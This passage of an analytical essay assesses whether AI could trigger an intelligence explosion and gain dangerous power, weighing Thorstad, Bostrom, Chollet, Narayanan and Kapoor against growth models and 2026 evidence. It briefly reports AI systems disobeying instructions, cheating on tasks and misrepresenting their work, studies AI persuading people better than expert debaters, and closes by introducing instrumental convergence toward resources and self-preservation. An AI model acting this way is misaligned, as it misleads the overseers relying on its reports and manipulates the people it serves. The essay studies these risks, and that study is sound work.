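Ord also describes a kind of growth between these two, in which the doublings keep getting shorter but nothing ever reaches infinity. It could happen if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers. In suitable units of time, a quantity growing this way from 2 reaches about 7 after one unit, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. So an argument against infinite growth doesn't rule out extremely fast growth.

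Thorstad emphasizes how long the acceleration would have to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations projections that Thorstad cites show it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

This history is a good warning against extending a curve, but it also supports the other side. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that population growth had sped up substantially over the last million years, roughly in proportion to the population's size. A critic who dismissed accelerating growth as absurd would have been wrong for most of human history. For AI, the important question is how far the acceleration would go before it stopped.

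### Obstacles to growth

Thorstad calls the hypothesis extraordinary, meaning that it is improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, and concludes that it needs very strong evidence. How strong depends on how much growth someone predicts. A person who expects machines to surpass us within months by as much as we surpass mice needs much stronger evidence than a person who expects AI research to go ten times as fast for a year or two.

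Thorstad then describes several things that could slow the growth, starting with good ideas becoming harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't solve this, because the easy ideas run out no matter who does the research. He adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

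That's true, but the research workforce also compounds. The growth equation in the previous section includes both effects, and progress speeds up or slows down depending on which is stronger. Some defenders build falling productivity into their models, which Thorstad treats as a concession. But once a model includes falling productivity, a sceptic needs to argue that r is below 1, and Thorstad doesn't estimate r.

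Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If AI could do nine tenths of a job instantly and the last tenth took as long as before, the whole job would go only ten times as fast. In general, if a share p of the work takes no time and the rest doesn't change,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p).

Thorstad argues that computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time, so there may be limited room to make them faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. I accept this as an argument against a thousandfold speed-up.

 

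But his own example allows a tenfold speed-up, which is what Chan and colleagues describe. To rule that out, a critic has to show that more than a tenth of AI research will stay at human speed. If half of it does, research can speed up at most twofold.

Finally, Thorstad argues that growth runs into physical limits. Pushing more energy through a circuit eventually overheats it, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Ord agrees that there must be ceilings, but they could be at very different levels. Growth might stop at the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks, or of intelligence itself. It might also stall well before any of these because of a weakness in the AI that started the process. Thorstad's argument shows that growth must end, but not whether it will end just above human level or far beyond it.

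### Straight lines and exponentials

Thorstad also argues that large increases in computing power produce only modest increases in intelligence. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance improved at best linearly. He adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would accept. If intelligence rises more slowly than computing power, exponential growth in intelligence requires computing power to grow even faster than exponentially.

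The chess and Go results use Elo ratings, and Ord objects that an Elo rating is a logarithm. Underneath it is a simpler measure, a player's strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. Every 400 Elo points multiply those odds by ten. Suppose that a chess program starts level with some fixed opponent and gains 50 points a year. Ignoring draws, its progress looks like this:

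| Years | Elo points gained | Odds of beating the opponent | Share of games won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same program, but the rating rises in a straight line, the odds of winning grow exponentially and the share of games won flattens out. The "linear" progress in chess and Go therefore reflects the choice of scale, and Thorstad can't use it to show that progress was slow.

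A score out of 100 has a different problem, because it can't keep growing exponentially however good the machine becomes. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and METR's time horizon is an obvious candidate. But Ord's objection applies to it too, since even an infinite horizon would mean only perfect reliability on tasks like METR's. A defender who picks the horizon because it grows exponentially repeats what Thorstad did with Elo.

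Thorstad is therefore right that anyone who predicts exponential growth in intelligence should say on what scale, and why growth on that scale would bring a matching ability to design better AI. Some claims hold even when the scale changes. For example, if a quantity reaches infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. But growth that is faster than exponential on one scale may not be on another. A measure that grows as 2^(t²) has a rising percentage growth rate, but its logarithm grows as t², which has a falling one.

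Comparing dates avoids much of this difficulty. If AI-driven research produces a certain system in 2028 and human researchers would have needed until 2035, AI has saved seven years, whatever scale is used to measure progress. But nobody can observe when the human researchers would have built it.

The loop in the previous section also depends less on a scale of intelligence than the argument Thorstad criticizes does. It depends on the number of AI researchers, which can be measured by counting copies of a program. How much research those copies would produce is a separate question.

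### What Chalmers and Bostrom left unproven

Chalmers compares Turing with an average person to show that small differences in ability lead to large differences in the machines people design. Thorstad finds two faults in this comparison, besides its being a single example. First, Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when nobody had used up the easy ideas, so his success is weak evidence about returns after many rounds of improvement. Second, Chalmers treats intelligence as if it were skill at design, but many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and still couldn't have designed a computer. Both criticisms seem right. They leave the proportionality thesis without much support, although they don't show that it is false.

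Bostrom offered more detail. He proposed that

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. An intelligence explosion requires a lot of optimization power during a long period of low recalcitrance.

Thorstad finds several of Bostrom's reasons for expecting the acceleration plausible but too weak to establish it. Engineers could probably improve a software copy of a human brain quickly once they had one, and an AI could learn from the whole Library of Congress, but neither makes it likely that the improvements would continue all the way to superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence, and that AI might start improving rapidly once its general reasoning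 became good enough. Thorstad replies that these suggestions restate the hypothesis instead of supporting it.

Bostrom's equation for an intelligence explosion is disputed. If a system's design effort is proportional to its intelligence, I, and recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the system) is constant, then dI/dt = cI, which is exponential growth. To get an explosion, Bostrom also assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that dI/dt = cI², which reaches infinity at a finite date. His evidence is Moore's law, the steady doubling in the capacity of chips. If roughly constant effort kept doubling capacity, each extra unit of capacity must have taken less effort than the last.

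Thorstad answers that recalcitrance was rising, because the effort wasn't constant (a doubling came to need eighteen times as much research) and because capacity isn't intelligence. The first point is weaker than it looks, because the eighteenfold rise is in effort per doubling, while Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit, and each doubling added far more units than the one before. Over the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, transistor density doubled about 21 times, or roughly two-million-fold, so the effort needed to add one more transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. With those figures, recalcitrance falls roughly as 1/I^0.8, and Bostrom's equation becomes dI/dt = cI^1.8, under which intelligence still reaches infinity in a finite time.

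Thorstad's case against Bostrom then depends on his other point, that capacity isn't intelligence. If intelligence is closer to the logarithm of capacity, recalcitrance did rise and the explosion no longer follows. So this disagreement also depends on the choice of scale, and Moore's law can't resolve it.

### A weaker hypothesis

Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author have replied to recent sceptics, and the forum post *Rebooting the singularity* summarises their reply. The reply separates a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which is supposed to be much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. It also defends strong growth, using evidence from machine learning and a new mathematical model. Kirk-Giannini (2026) gave nearly the same defence in *Rebooting the Singularity*, a lecture at Syracuse University. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*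 takes a similar position. It concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but maintains that AI could still improve itself enough in a short time to matter for safety.

The reply uses a more modest definition than Thorstad's, a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. This definition doesn't require machines to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, so it gives up much of what Thorstad attacked. The reply is still fair if the argument for catastrophe needs only the weaker claim, but a defender then has to say how fast the progress would be and how long it would last. A twofold speed-up that lasts a year gains one extra year of progress, while a tenfold speed-up gains nine.

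Davidson and his co-author assume that the effective number of AI researchers grows in direct proportion to computing power, adjusted for better software. One reader of the forum post objected that a chatbot's answers don't get twice as good when it thinks for twice as long, and that a thousand copies of one AI system aren't like a thousand people with different training and ideas.

The post's author answered with a thought experiment in which a machine could duplicate Ava, a talented researcher at a top laboratory. The copies would begin with the same ideas, but they could work on different problems and retrain. A company that hired more engineers instead would eventually have to take less talented ones. The reader agreed that a few extra Avas would help roughly in proportion to their number, but thought that a company made up entirely of Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with all of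 her blind spots.

The growth equation shows how much this matters. Let γ (gamma) measure how well extra copies turn into extra research, so that E = kA^γ instead of kA. The growth rate then becomes

growth rate = c × A^(γλ−β),

and progress accelerates only if γ is above β/λ, which is 1/r. With the r of 1.39 from the worked example, γ has to be above 0.72. At that value, a hundred times as many copies are worth about 28 times as many researchers. If they are worth less than that, progress doesn't accelerate. The author of the post is confident that γ is close to 1, but that confidence comes from the story about Ava and not from data, since nobody has yet run a laboratory staffed by millions of copies.

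### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers also need to test their ideas, and the tests use the same scarce chips that the AI researchers run on. If a company went from 2,000 human researchers to 20 million AI ones without buying more chips, each researcher would have at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power for experiments, and in practice less, because some of the chips would be used to run the AI researchers.

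How much this slows research depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If L is the number of researchers, K is the computing power for experiments and the two start out equally important, a standard formula for the amount of research is

research = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K. The table shows how much research is done, compared with the starting level, when only the number of researchers grows.

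| Increase in researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |

If σ is 0.5, AI researchers can at most double the pace of research, however many there are. If σ is 2, having ten thousand times as many researchers makes research more than two thousand times faster. These values are only illustrations, but because the results differ so much, the dispute over experiments could matter more than the exact value of r.

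Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. They cite Whitfill and Wu's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), which finds that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. If small experiments are enough, more efficient software lets the same chips run more of them. But if an experiment always needs, say, 1% of the computing power of the largest training run, and that run always uses the same share of a fixed supply of chips, the number of experiments never rises and a growing workforce has to share them.

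Nobody knows which description is closer to the truth. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scale. But researchers already extrapolate from very small models to much larger ones, and better research could improve those extrapolations. AI researchers might also need fewer experiments if they were better at choosing them. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

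### Data

Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Human demonstrations will also become less useful, because people may struggle to show a superhuman system how to do better. Developers have partly overcome this in mathematics and programming by letting models make many attempts at a problem and learn from the successful ones.

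AI research suits this method fairly well, since an AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves. Biology suits it less well because feedback from real experiments is slower, noisier and more expensive. A shortage of data might therefore hold back progress in other fields without stopping the software loop.

Ord thinks it isn't clear that present methods, even with unlimited computing power, would produce a system that excels at tasks where no simple rule can rate the quality of the answer. An explosion in efficiency, even to infinity, could in principle leave AI worse than people at some kinds of intellectual work, and so short of superintelligence in the usual sense.

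### Tasks that resist automation

The formula for bottlenecks gives a fixed limit only if the share of work that AI can do stays fixed. If people still have to do 10% of the work this year, 5% next year and 2.5% the year after, the greatest possible speed-up rises from tenfold to 20-fold to 40-fold. The remaining human work limits the pace at any given moment, but the pace can keep rising as that work shrinks.

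In a 2026 paper, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek examined when automating AI research produces explosive growth. Chan and colleagues summarise the result as showing that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks slow the process. This answers the claim that *any* task that resists automation must prevent an explosion. It doesn't show that automation will be fast enough, and Chan and colleagues admit that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would slow progress. Designing good tests may be one task that stays difficult, judging by the evaluations that AI models produced for METR.

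The theoretical work on this question comes from a fairly small group. Davidson and Korinek also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues. Davidson wrote the reply to the sceptics and works at Forethought, which produced several of the estimates of r. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

### Work that has to happen in order

Adding researchers doesn't always speed up research. If a project needs twelve experiments that each take a week and depend on the result of the previous one, it takes twelve weeks. A million extra researchers can run other projects in that time, but they can't finish this one sooner unless they shorten an experiment or find a way to skip one. The economist Philip Trammell calls this limit "bounded parallelizability" in the title of a 2026 paper.

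A long training run is the clearest example of a slow process that could limit progress. Developers can avoid some of the delay by improving an existing model or by making training faster, as described in the previous section. It is unclear how far either method can go, and Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much such processes would limit progress.

A laboratory can get faster results by running smaller experiments, but if those results don't hold for large models, it saves time only by making worse decisions. The limits on computing power and time may therefore be harder to overcome together than either would be alone.

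### What AI companies have measured

AI already does some AI research, so it should be possible to check how strong the feedback loop is so far. Most of the figures come from AI companies, and most measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research has become.

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that the share of its research and development work done by AI on its own, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings behind the second. OpenAI says it uses AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, and Google says AI assists with almost all of its programming, technical design and generation of research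 ideas.

The increase from 1% to 26% in about five months is striking, but these figures are shares of work, not speed-ups. If the 26% used to take up 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, the formula for bottlenecks implies that research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. Anthropic's 80% refers only to code, so it doesn't imply the fivefold speed-up that the same calculation would give for 80% of all research time. If writing code used to take up half of a researcher's time and AI removed 80% of that half, research would go about 1.7 times as fast.

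Even these numbers could be too high, because people still have to give AI instructions and check its results. They could also be too low if AI lets a company try ideas it would never have had time for. The share of code written by AI doesn't measure either effect, and it rises when AI writes long programs that a person would have kept short.

Chan and colleagues list several achievements that concern research more directly. AI systems have independently found better solutions to one AI safety research problem than human experts did. An automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. A workshop is usually easier to get into than the main conference, so this early demonstration is not evidence that AI can run a research programme.

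AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. AI systems can also be less useful in practice than their benchmark scores suggest. Chan and colleagues cite *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, a March 2026 study by Whitfill, Wu and others, which found that many of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known programming test weren't good enough for a real project to accept.

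Naam found that OpenAI's AI improved more slowly on the company's internal tasks than METR's benchmark had suggested, which is another reason for caution. AI could take over a growing share of the work at these companies while the part that nobody has to check grows slowly.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI can make research faster without causing an explosion. As a rough guide, the growth equation implies that with r at 1.39, progress accelerates only if doubling the quality of AI software raises effective research effort by more than about 65%, or about 78% with Forethought's central estimate of 1.2. While people do most of the important work, a doubling in software quality would raise research effort by much less than this. As AI takes over more of the work, it would come closer to doubling research effort.

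*The economics of recursive self-improvement*, which Tom Cunningham and eight other researchers published in July 2026, examines this threshold. Chan and colleagues cite it when they conclude that the productivity gains from automating AI research haven't yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. Their conclusion that the gains still fall short supports the sceptics about the present, but their view that newer systems are getting close is a forecast that depends on r, the four limits and how quickly companies automate the remaining work.

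Chan and colleagues also mention tentative extrapolations in which, by the middle of 2028, AI could carry out research projects that take a person months. If that happens and progress still doesn't accelerate, Thorstad's bottlenecks would be a likely explanation. If progress accelerates well before then, the bottlenecks must be weaker than he thinks. We would learn much more from either result than from the present figures.

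Better data could help before 2028. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their research spending among human staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Those numbers would improve estimates of r and of how far AI labour can replace experiments. Some companies voluntarily publish indicators of automation, but the reporting is incomplete and uneven, and much of the necessary information is available only inside the companies that are automating their own research.

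## From faster progress to superintelligence and power

Even if AI research does start to accelerate, the argument still needs two assumptions, which people often treat as one. The first is that progress continues until AI far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual task. The second is that intelligence on that scale brings power over the world. Someone can accept either assumption without the other. A brilliant AI system might have no way to act on its ideas, and a fairly ordinary one could be very powerful if a government put it in charge of an army.

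### How high the ceiling is

Ord names two more ceilings besides those in the previous section (silicon chips, neural networks, intelligence itself and weaknesses in the AI that starts the process). One is how much intelligence a given amount of energy and matter can support. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow. The other is training data, which leaves out a lot of what people know but can't put into words, or know only from being in a particular situation.

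An intelligence explosion might stop before it reaches the limits of intelligence. People sometimes assume, without saying so, that it wouldn't, and they picture a machine that knows everything and reasons perfectly. But even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game stacked against it, and might be unable to predict a chaotic system. Ord adds that two explosions could end at different levels.

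His list doesn't show where the ceilings are. A critic of the argument for catastrophe needs one fairly close to human level. The energy of a single star sets a limit far above that, but a shortage of training data or some weakness in neural networks might set one close enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, offer some evidence that there is plenty of room for improvement. By one very rough measure, language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain has used by adulthood, so much more efficient learning must be possible. This comparison can't show that anything better than a brain is possible, but they expect so for a separate reason. Evolution didn't shape people to do science, and it would be a strange coincidence if human brains were nevertheless close to the best possible tool for it.

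Even if every ceiling is high, Ord still objects that the growth models describe an explosion in AI labour, not in intelligence. If efficiency rose a millionfold while the AI stayed about as clever as a good professional, its developer could run a million times as many copies, or fewer copies at much higher speed. Bostrom would count some such systems as superintelligent, because he allows for superintelligence through speed or numbers. It is less clear whether they would be better than the best people in nearly every field, since some fields may need an ability that none of the copies has.

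Efficiency may also share a weakness of METR's time horizon, which could reach infinity without the AI becoming good at anything new. If a system makes mistakes at random, averaging one hour between them, it completes a one-hour task without error 37% of the time. Its success rate on that task rises to 90% when the average is ten hours and 99.9% when it is a thousand, but even an infinite average would only bring it to 100%. If efficiency is a measure like this, then even with r well above 1, the growth models would show only that AI becomes extremely cheap and plentiful at the things it can already do, not that it becomes superintelligent.

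### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence depends on its environment, so a machine can't become vastly more capable just by redesigning itself. In an interview excerpt, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real and that people can speed up any kind of problem-solving, but denies that it usually leads to an explosion. He argues that "no system exists in isolation", so improving one part makes another the bottleneck.

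If Chollet is right, the simplest form of Good's story fails. A machine sealed in a data centre and rewriting its own code would soon run short of things it could only get from outside, such as new observations or better instruments. But AI connected to laboratories and to millions of other AI systems might still improve very quickly, because it could work on many bottlenecks at once. The objection also does not rule out superintelligence that arrives slowly, through ordinary progress. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky remarked that AI had recently become much better at the board game Go, and very fast, without anything he would call self-improving AI.

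Chollet had also complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as "a kind of superpower" that gives its owners almost supernatural control over their surroundings. Yudkowsky answered that this was a good description of how a human would look to a chimpanzee. He added that, from the standpoint of 1517, the civilisation of 2017 could be said to have magic.

I think the two examples support different sides. Humans developed space travel and chimpanzees didn't, so a difference in brains can matter enormously. But a person born in 1517 had much the same brain as one born in 2017. Most of the "magic" came from five centuries of accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions, which is close to Chollet's point. AI is unusual because a language model learns from a large part of what people wrote down over those centuries before anyone uses it. It wouldn't have to rediscover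 chemistry, but it would still need someone's laboratory to run experiments.

### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, but they object to the next step in the argument. They argue that power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters for humanity's future, and that people can stop capable AI systems from acquiring too much of it.

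Narayanan and Kapoor support the distinction with human history. Modern people differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and technology let them change the planet's climate. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) draws a similar line between intelligence, meaning an individual's cognitive capacity, and "techne", a broader ability to solve problems with aids such as technology. Since people have always extended their abilities with tools, Narayanan and Kapoor think the fair comparison is between AI and people *who are using AI*. They see no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than those people.

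That comparison is less reassuring when the person adds nothing to the AI's work. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a chess player working with an AI can hardly do better than play the moves it recommends, but they expect few important real-world tasks to be like chess. If many are, "a person acting with AI" could come to mean someone who approves the AI's decisions, and that person's power would depend on being willing and able to reject them.

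The other half of their case is that adoption is slow. They argue that a breakthrough in AI methods changes little until companies build products with it and people decide to use them. Similarly, electrification hardly appeared in the productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned whole factories around production lines.

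The need for safety also slows the development and use of AI. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades because their developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the disease.

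Many people can also use a technology without using it much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That share has probably risen since. Radiology provides an example over a longer period. According to Prospect, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said nine years before its article that hospitals should stop training radiologists, a prediction he has since withdrawn. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did when Hinton made the prediction.

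Software should be the easiest place for AI to show results, since a new program needs no factory. Even there, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity far more than it raised the number of software releases. The previous section's bottleneck formula would predict such a gap, because a release also requires testing, design and deciding what is worth building. The gap may narrow as AI takes on those jobs too.

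All of this is good evidence against a sudden transformation of the whole economy. It is weaker evidence about power, which doesn't have to come from widespread adoption of AI. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day the model finishes training, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to adopt it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the essay, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces speed limits.

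### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI can do nearly all the intellectual work in research, the world will probably make a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They think AI is likely to reach that point within two decades, and possibly within a few years.

Their argument compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort rises by about 4% a year worldwide. They estimate that the computing power needed to run AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, and that the computing power available for running it grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these would let the number of AI systems doing research grow 25-fold a year. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI contributes little, but once AI matches the human contribution, the total starts to grow at something like the AI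 rate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a version of the growth equation to calculate that a tenfold speed-up would require research effort to rise at least 600-fold over the decade, because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate each other's work. A rough check gives a similar number. Effort growing at 4% a year would rise about 50-fold over an ordinary century. Doing the same work in a tenth of the time takes ten times as many people at every stage, so effort would end the decade at about 500 times its starting level.

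In their conservative scenario, growth in AI research effort slows to fivefold a year after AI matches people. That still comes to roughly a ten-million-fold increase over a decade, which in their model would produce more than three hundred years of progress. (A later passage puts the low end at ten billion-fold, which doesn't match.)

MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that research also needs equipment and experiments, and that some experiments can't be sped up. They answer that progress depends on the average field and not the slowest one, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if drug trials took as long as ever. With so much thinking available, researchers could also plan each experiment in great detail, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. To allow for the remaining delays, MacAskill and Moorhouse round their 600-fold requirement up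 to 1,000 and multiply it by ten. Even their conservative scenario exceeds this new requirement by a factor of a thousand.

A multiplier is the wrong kind of allowance if experiments set a hard limit. In the previous section's example where thinking was a poor substitute for experiments, research at most doubled, however many AI researchers there were. A ten-million-fold increase would do no better than a ten-thousand-fold one. So the enormous margin is reassuring only if thinking can replace experiments fairly well, which is the point in dispute.

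Averaging progress across fields also weakens the link to power. A century of progress in pure mathematics wouldn't by itself give anyone control over the physical world. Such control depends more on materials, energy, biology and manufacturing, where experiments matter most. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly answer this by predicting that AI and robots will eventually build more robots, factories and power plants with little human labour. They compare the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person, but they expect rapid improvement.

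Both pairs of writers think human institutions change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will hold the technology back. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that the technology will advance faster than institutions can adapt. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

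Much depends on how easily people can refuse to use an AI system. A hospital can decline an unreliable diagnostic tool and carry on as before, but a government whose rival has a new weapon may feel it can't wait for the usual tests. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI, where refusal would be hardest, out of their analysis, partly because it involves classified capabilities.

### A prediction about forecasting

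Narayanan and Kapoor made one prediction specific enough to check. They think people already perform about as well as anyone could in many areas, because the remaining errors come from chance. They named forecasting and persuasion as two such areas.

They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, least of all when those people work in teams and have simple software to help them.

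When they wrote this in April 2025, the best human forecasters were ahead of AI. They were still ahead in February 2026, when Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, announced a new benchmark for AI. It projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the platform's seasonal tournament for the first time, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

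The result is impressive, but it doesn't meet the conditions. Metaculus Cup entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and beating them individually is different from beating a trained team. The questions included restrictions on data centres, a hantavirus outbreak and the price of oil, so only some were geopolitical.

A better comparison comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026 the institute found that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters, meaning that their results were statistically indistinguishable. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports the finding and likens the tournament successes to "exhibition results". This caution is somewhat more credible because the writer works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts.

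Narayanan and Kapoor's theory predicts parity. If people are already near the limit of what anyone can know about an election, AI should match them but not pull ahead. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes the theory's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. AI closed the gap in forecasting so fast that the forecasting prediction may soon be falsified, but it is premature to say that it already has been. A clear and lasting AI lead over trained teams on political questions would falsify it.

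It is also unclear how well AI can make harder kinds of forecast. The cup covers only about four months ahead, and AI forecasters are too new to have a record over several years. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Someone choosing between plans would want forecasts of this kind, and experts at the institute thought that AI was still worse at them than the top human forecasters.

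### A prediction about persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They deliberately specified self-interest because many experiments measure only whether people changed their minds, which requires no sacrifice. Other experiments test whether people will give up a small bonus to charity, but Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed those in advance because people often give to charity anyway.

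*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test so far. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters shifted participants' ratings by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by about 13.

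The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This coaching narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. When the researchers also made the AI write at human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. Without those limits, its messages averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second, compared with 54 words and 95 seconds for the debaters.

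Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than people because it fits more factual claims into a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 when slowed down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas. They were unsure how much allowance to make for minor human limitations such as impatience, and a defender might count typing speed as one. A human debater with a bank of ready-made paragraphs might also do better, but nobody has tested that. Outside an experiment, though, there is no reason to slow an AI system down to make the contest fair.

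In another experiment, AI competed with professional fundraisers to raise money for Save the Children, a charity the fundraisers' firm had represented for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI by 21.3 pence. The money was real, but the amounts were very small, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted this kind of test.

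The effects also faded. Among the people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the charity experiment, participants made a new decision about donating, and neither AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on it.

The experiments here don't refute the prediction as written, because none shows AI talking people into something that seriously harms them, and researchers could hardly run one that did ethically. They do weaken the reasoning behind it, which is that the best human persuaders are already close to the limit. If that were true, AI shouldn't have beaten world-class debaters by more than half of the debaters' own effect. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on this reasoning when they discuss controlling AI. They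 call the problem much more tractable if AI isn't meaningfully more capable than people working with it, "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern". There is now evidence for that concern, at least in text conversations with strangers.

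## From powerful AI to a threat to humanity

The last step of the argument requires a claim about what the AI would try to do, because superintelligence and real power don't by themselves make an AI dangerous. It might use both to cure diseases.

Defenders of the argument usually rely on two ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Instrumental convergence holds that agents with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources and self-preservation. If both are true, even an AI with a harmless-sounding goal might come into conflict with people.

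### How the two ideas lead to conflict

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. When Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in 2012, his examples of possible final goals were counting grains of sand and making as many paperclips as possible. He argued that a member of a social species may care about its reputation or resent free-riders, but an artificial mind need not do either. The thesis is meant to counter the reassuring idea that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be wise, and therefore good.

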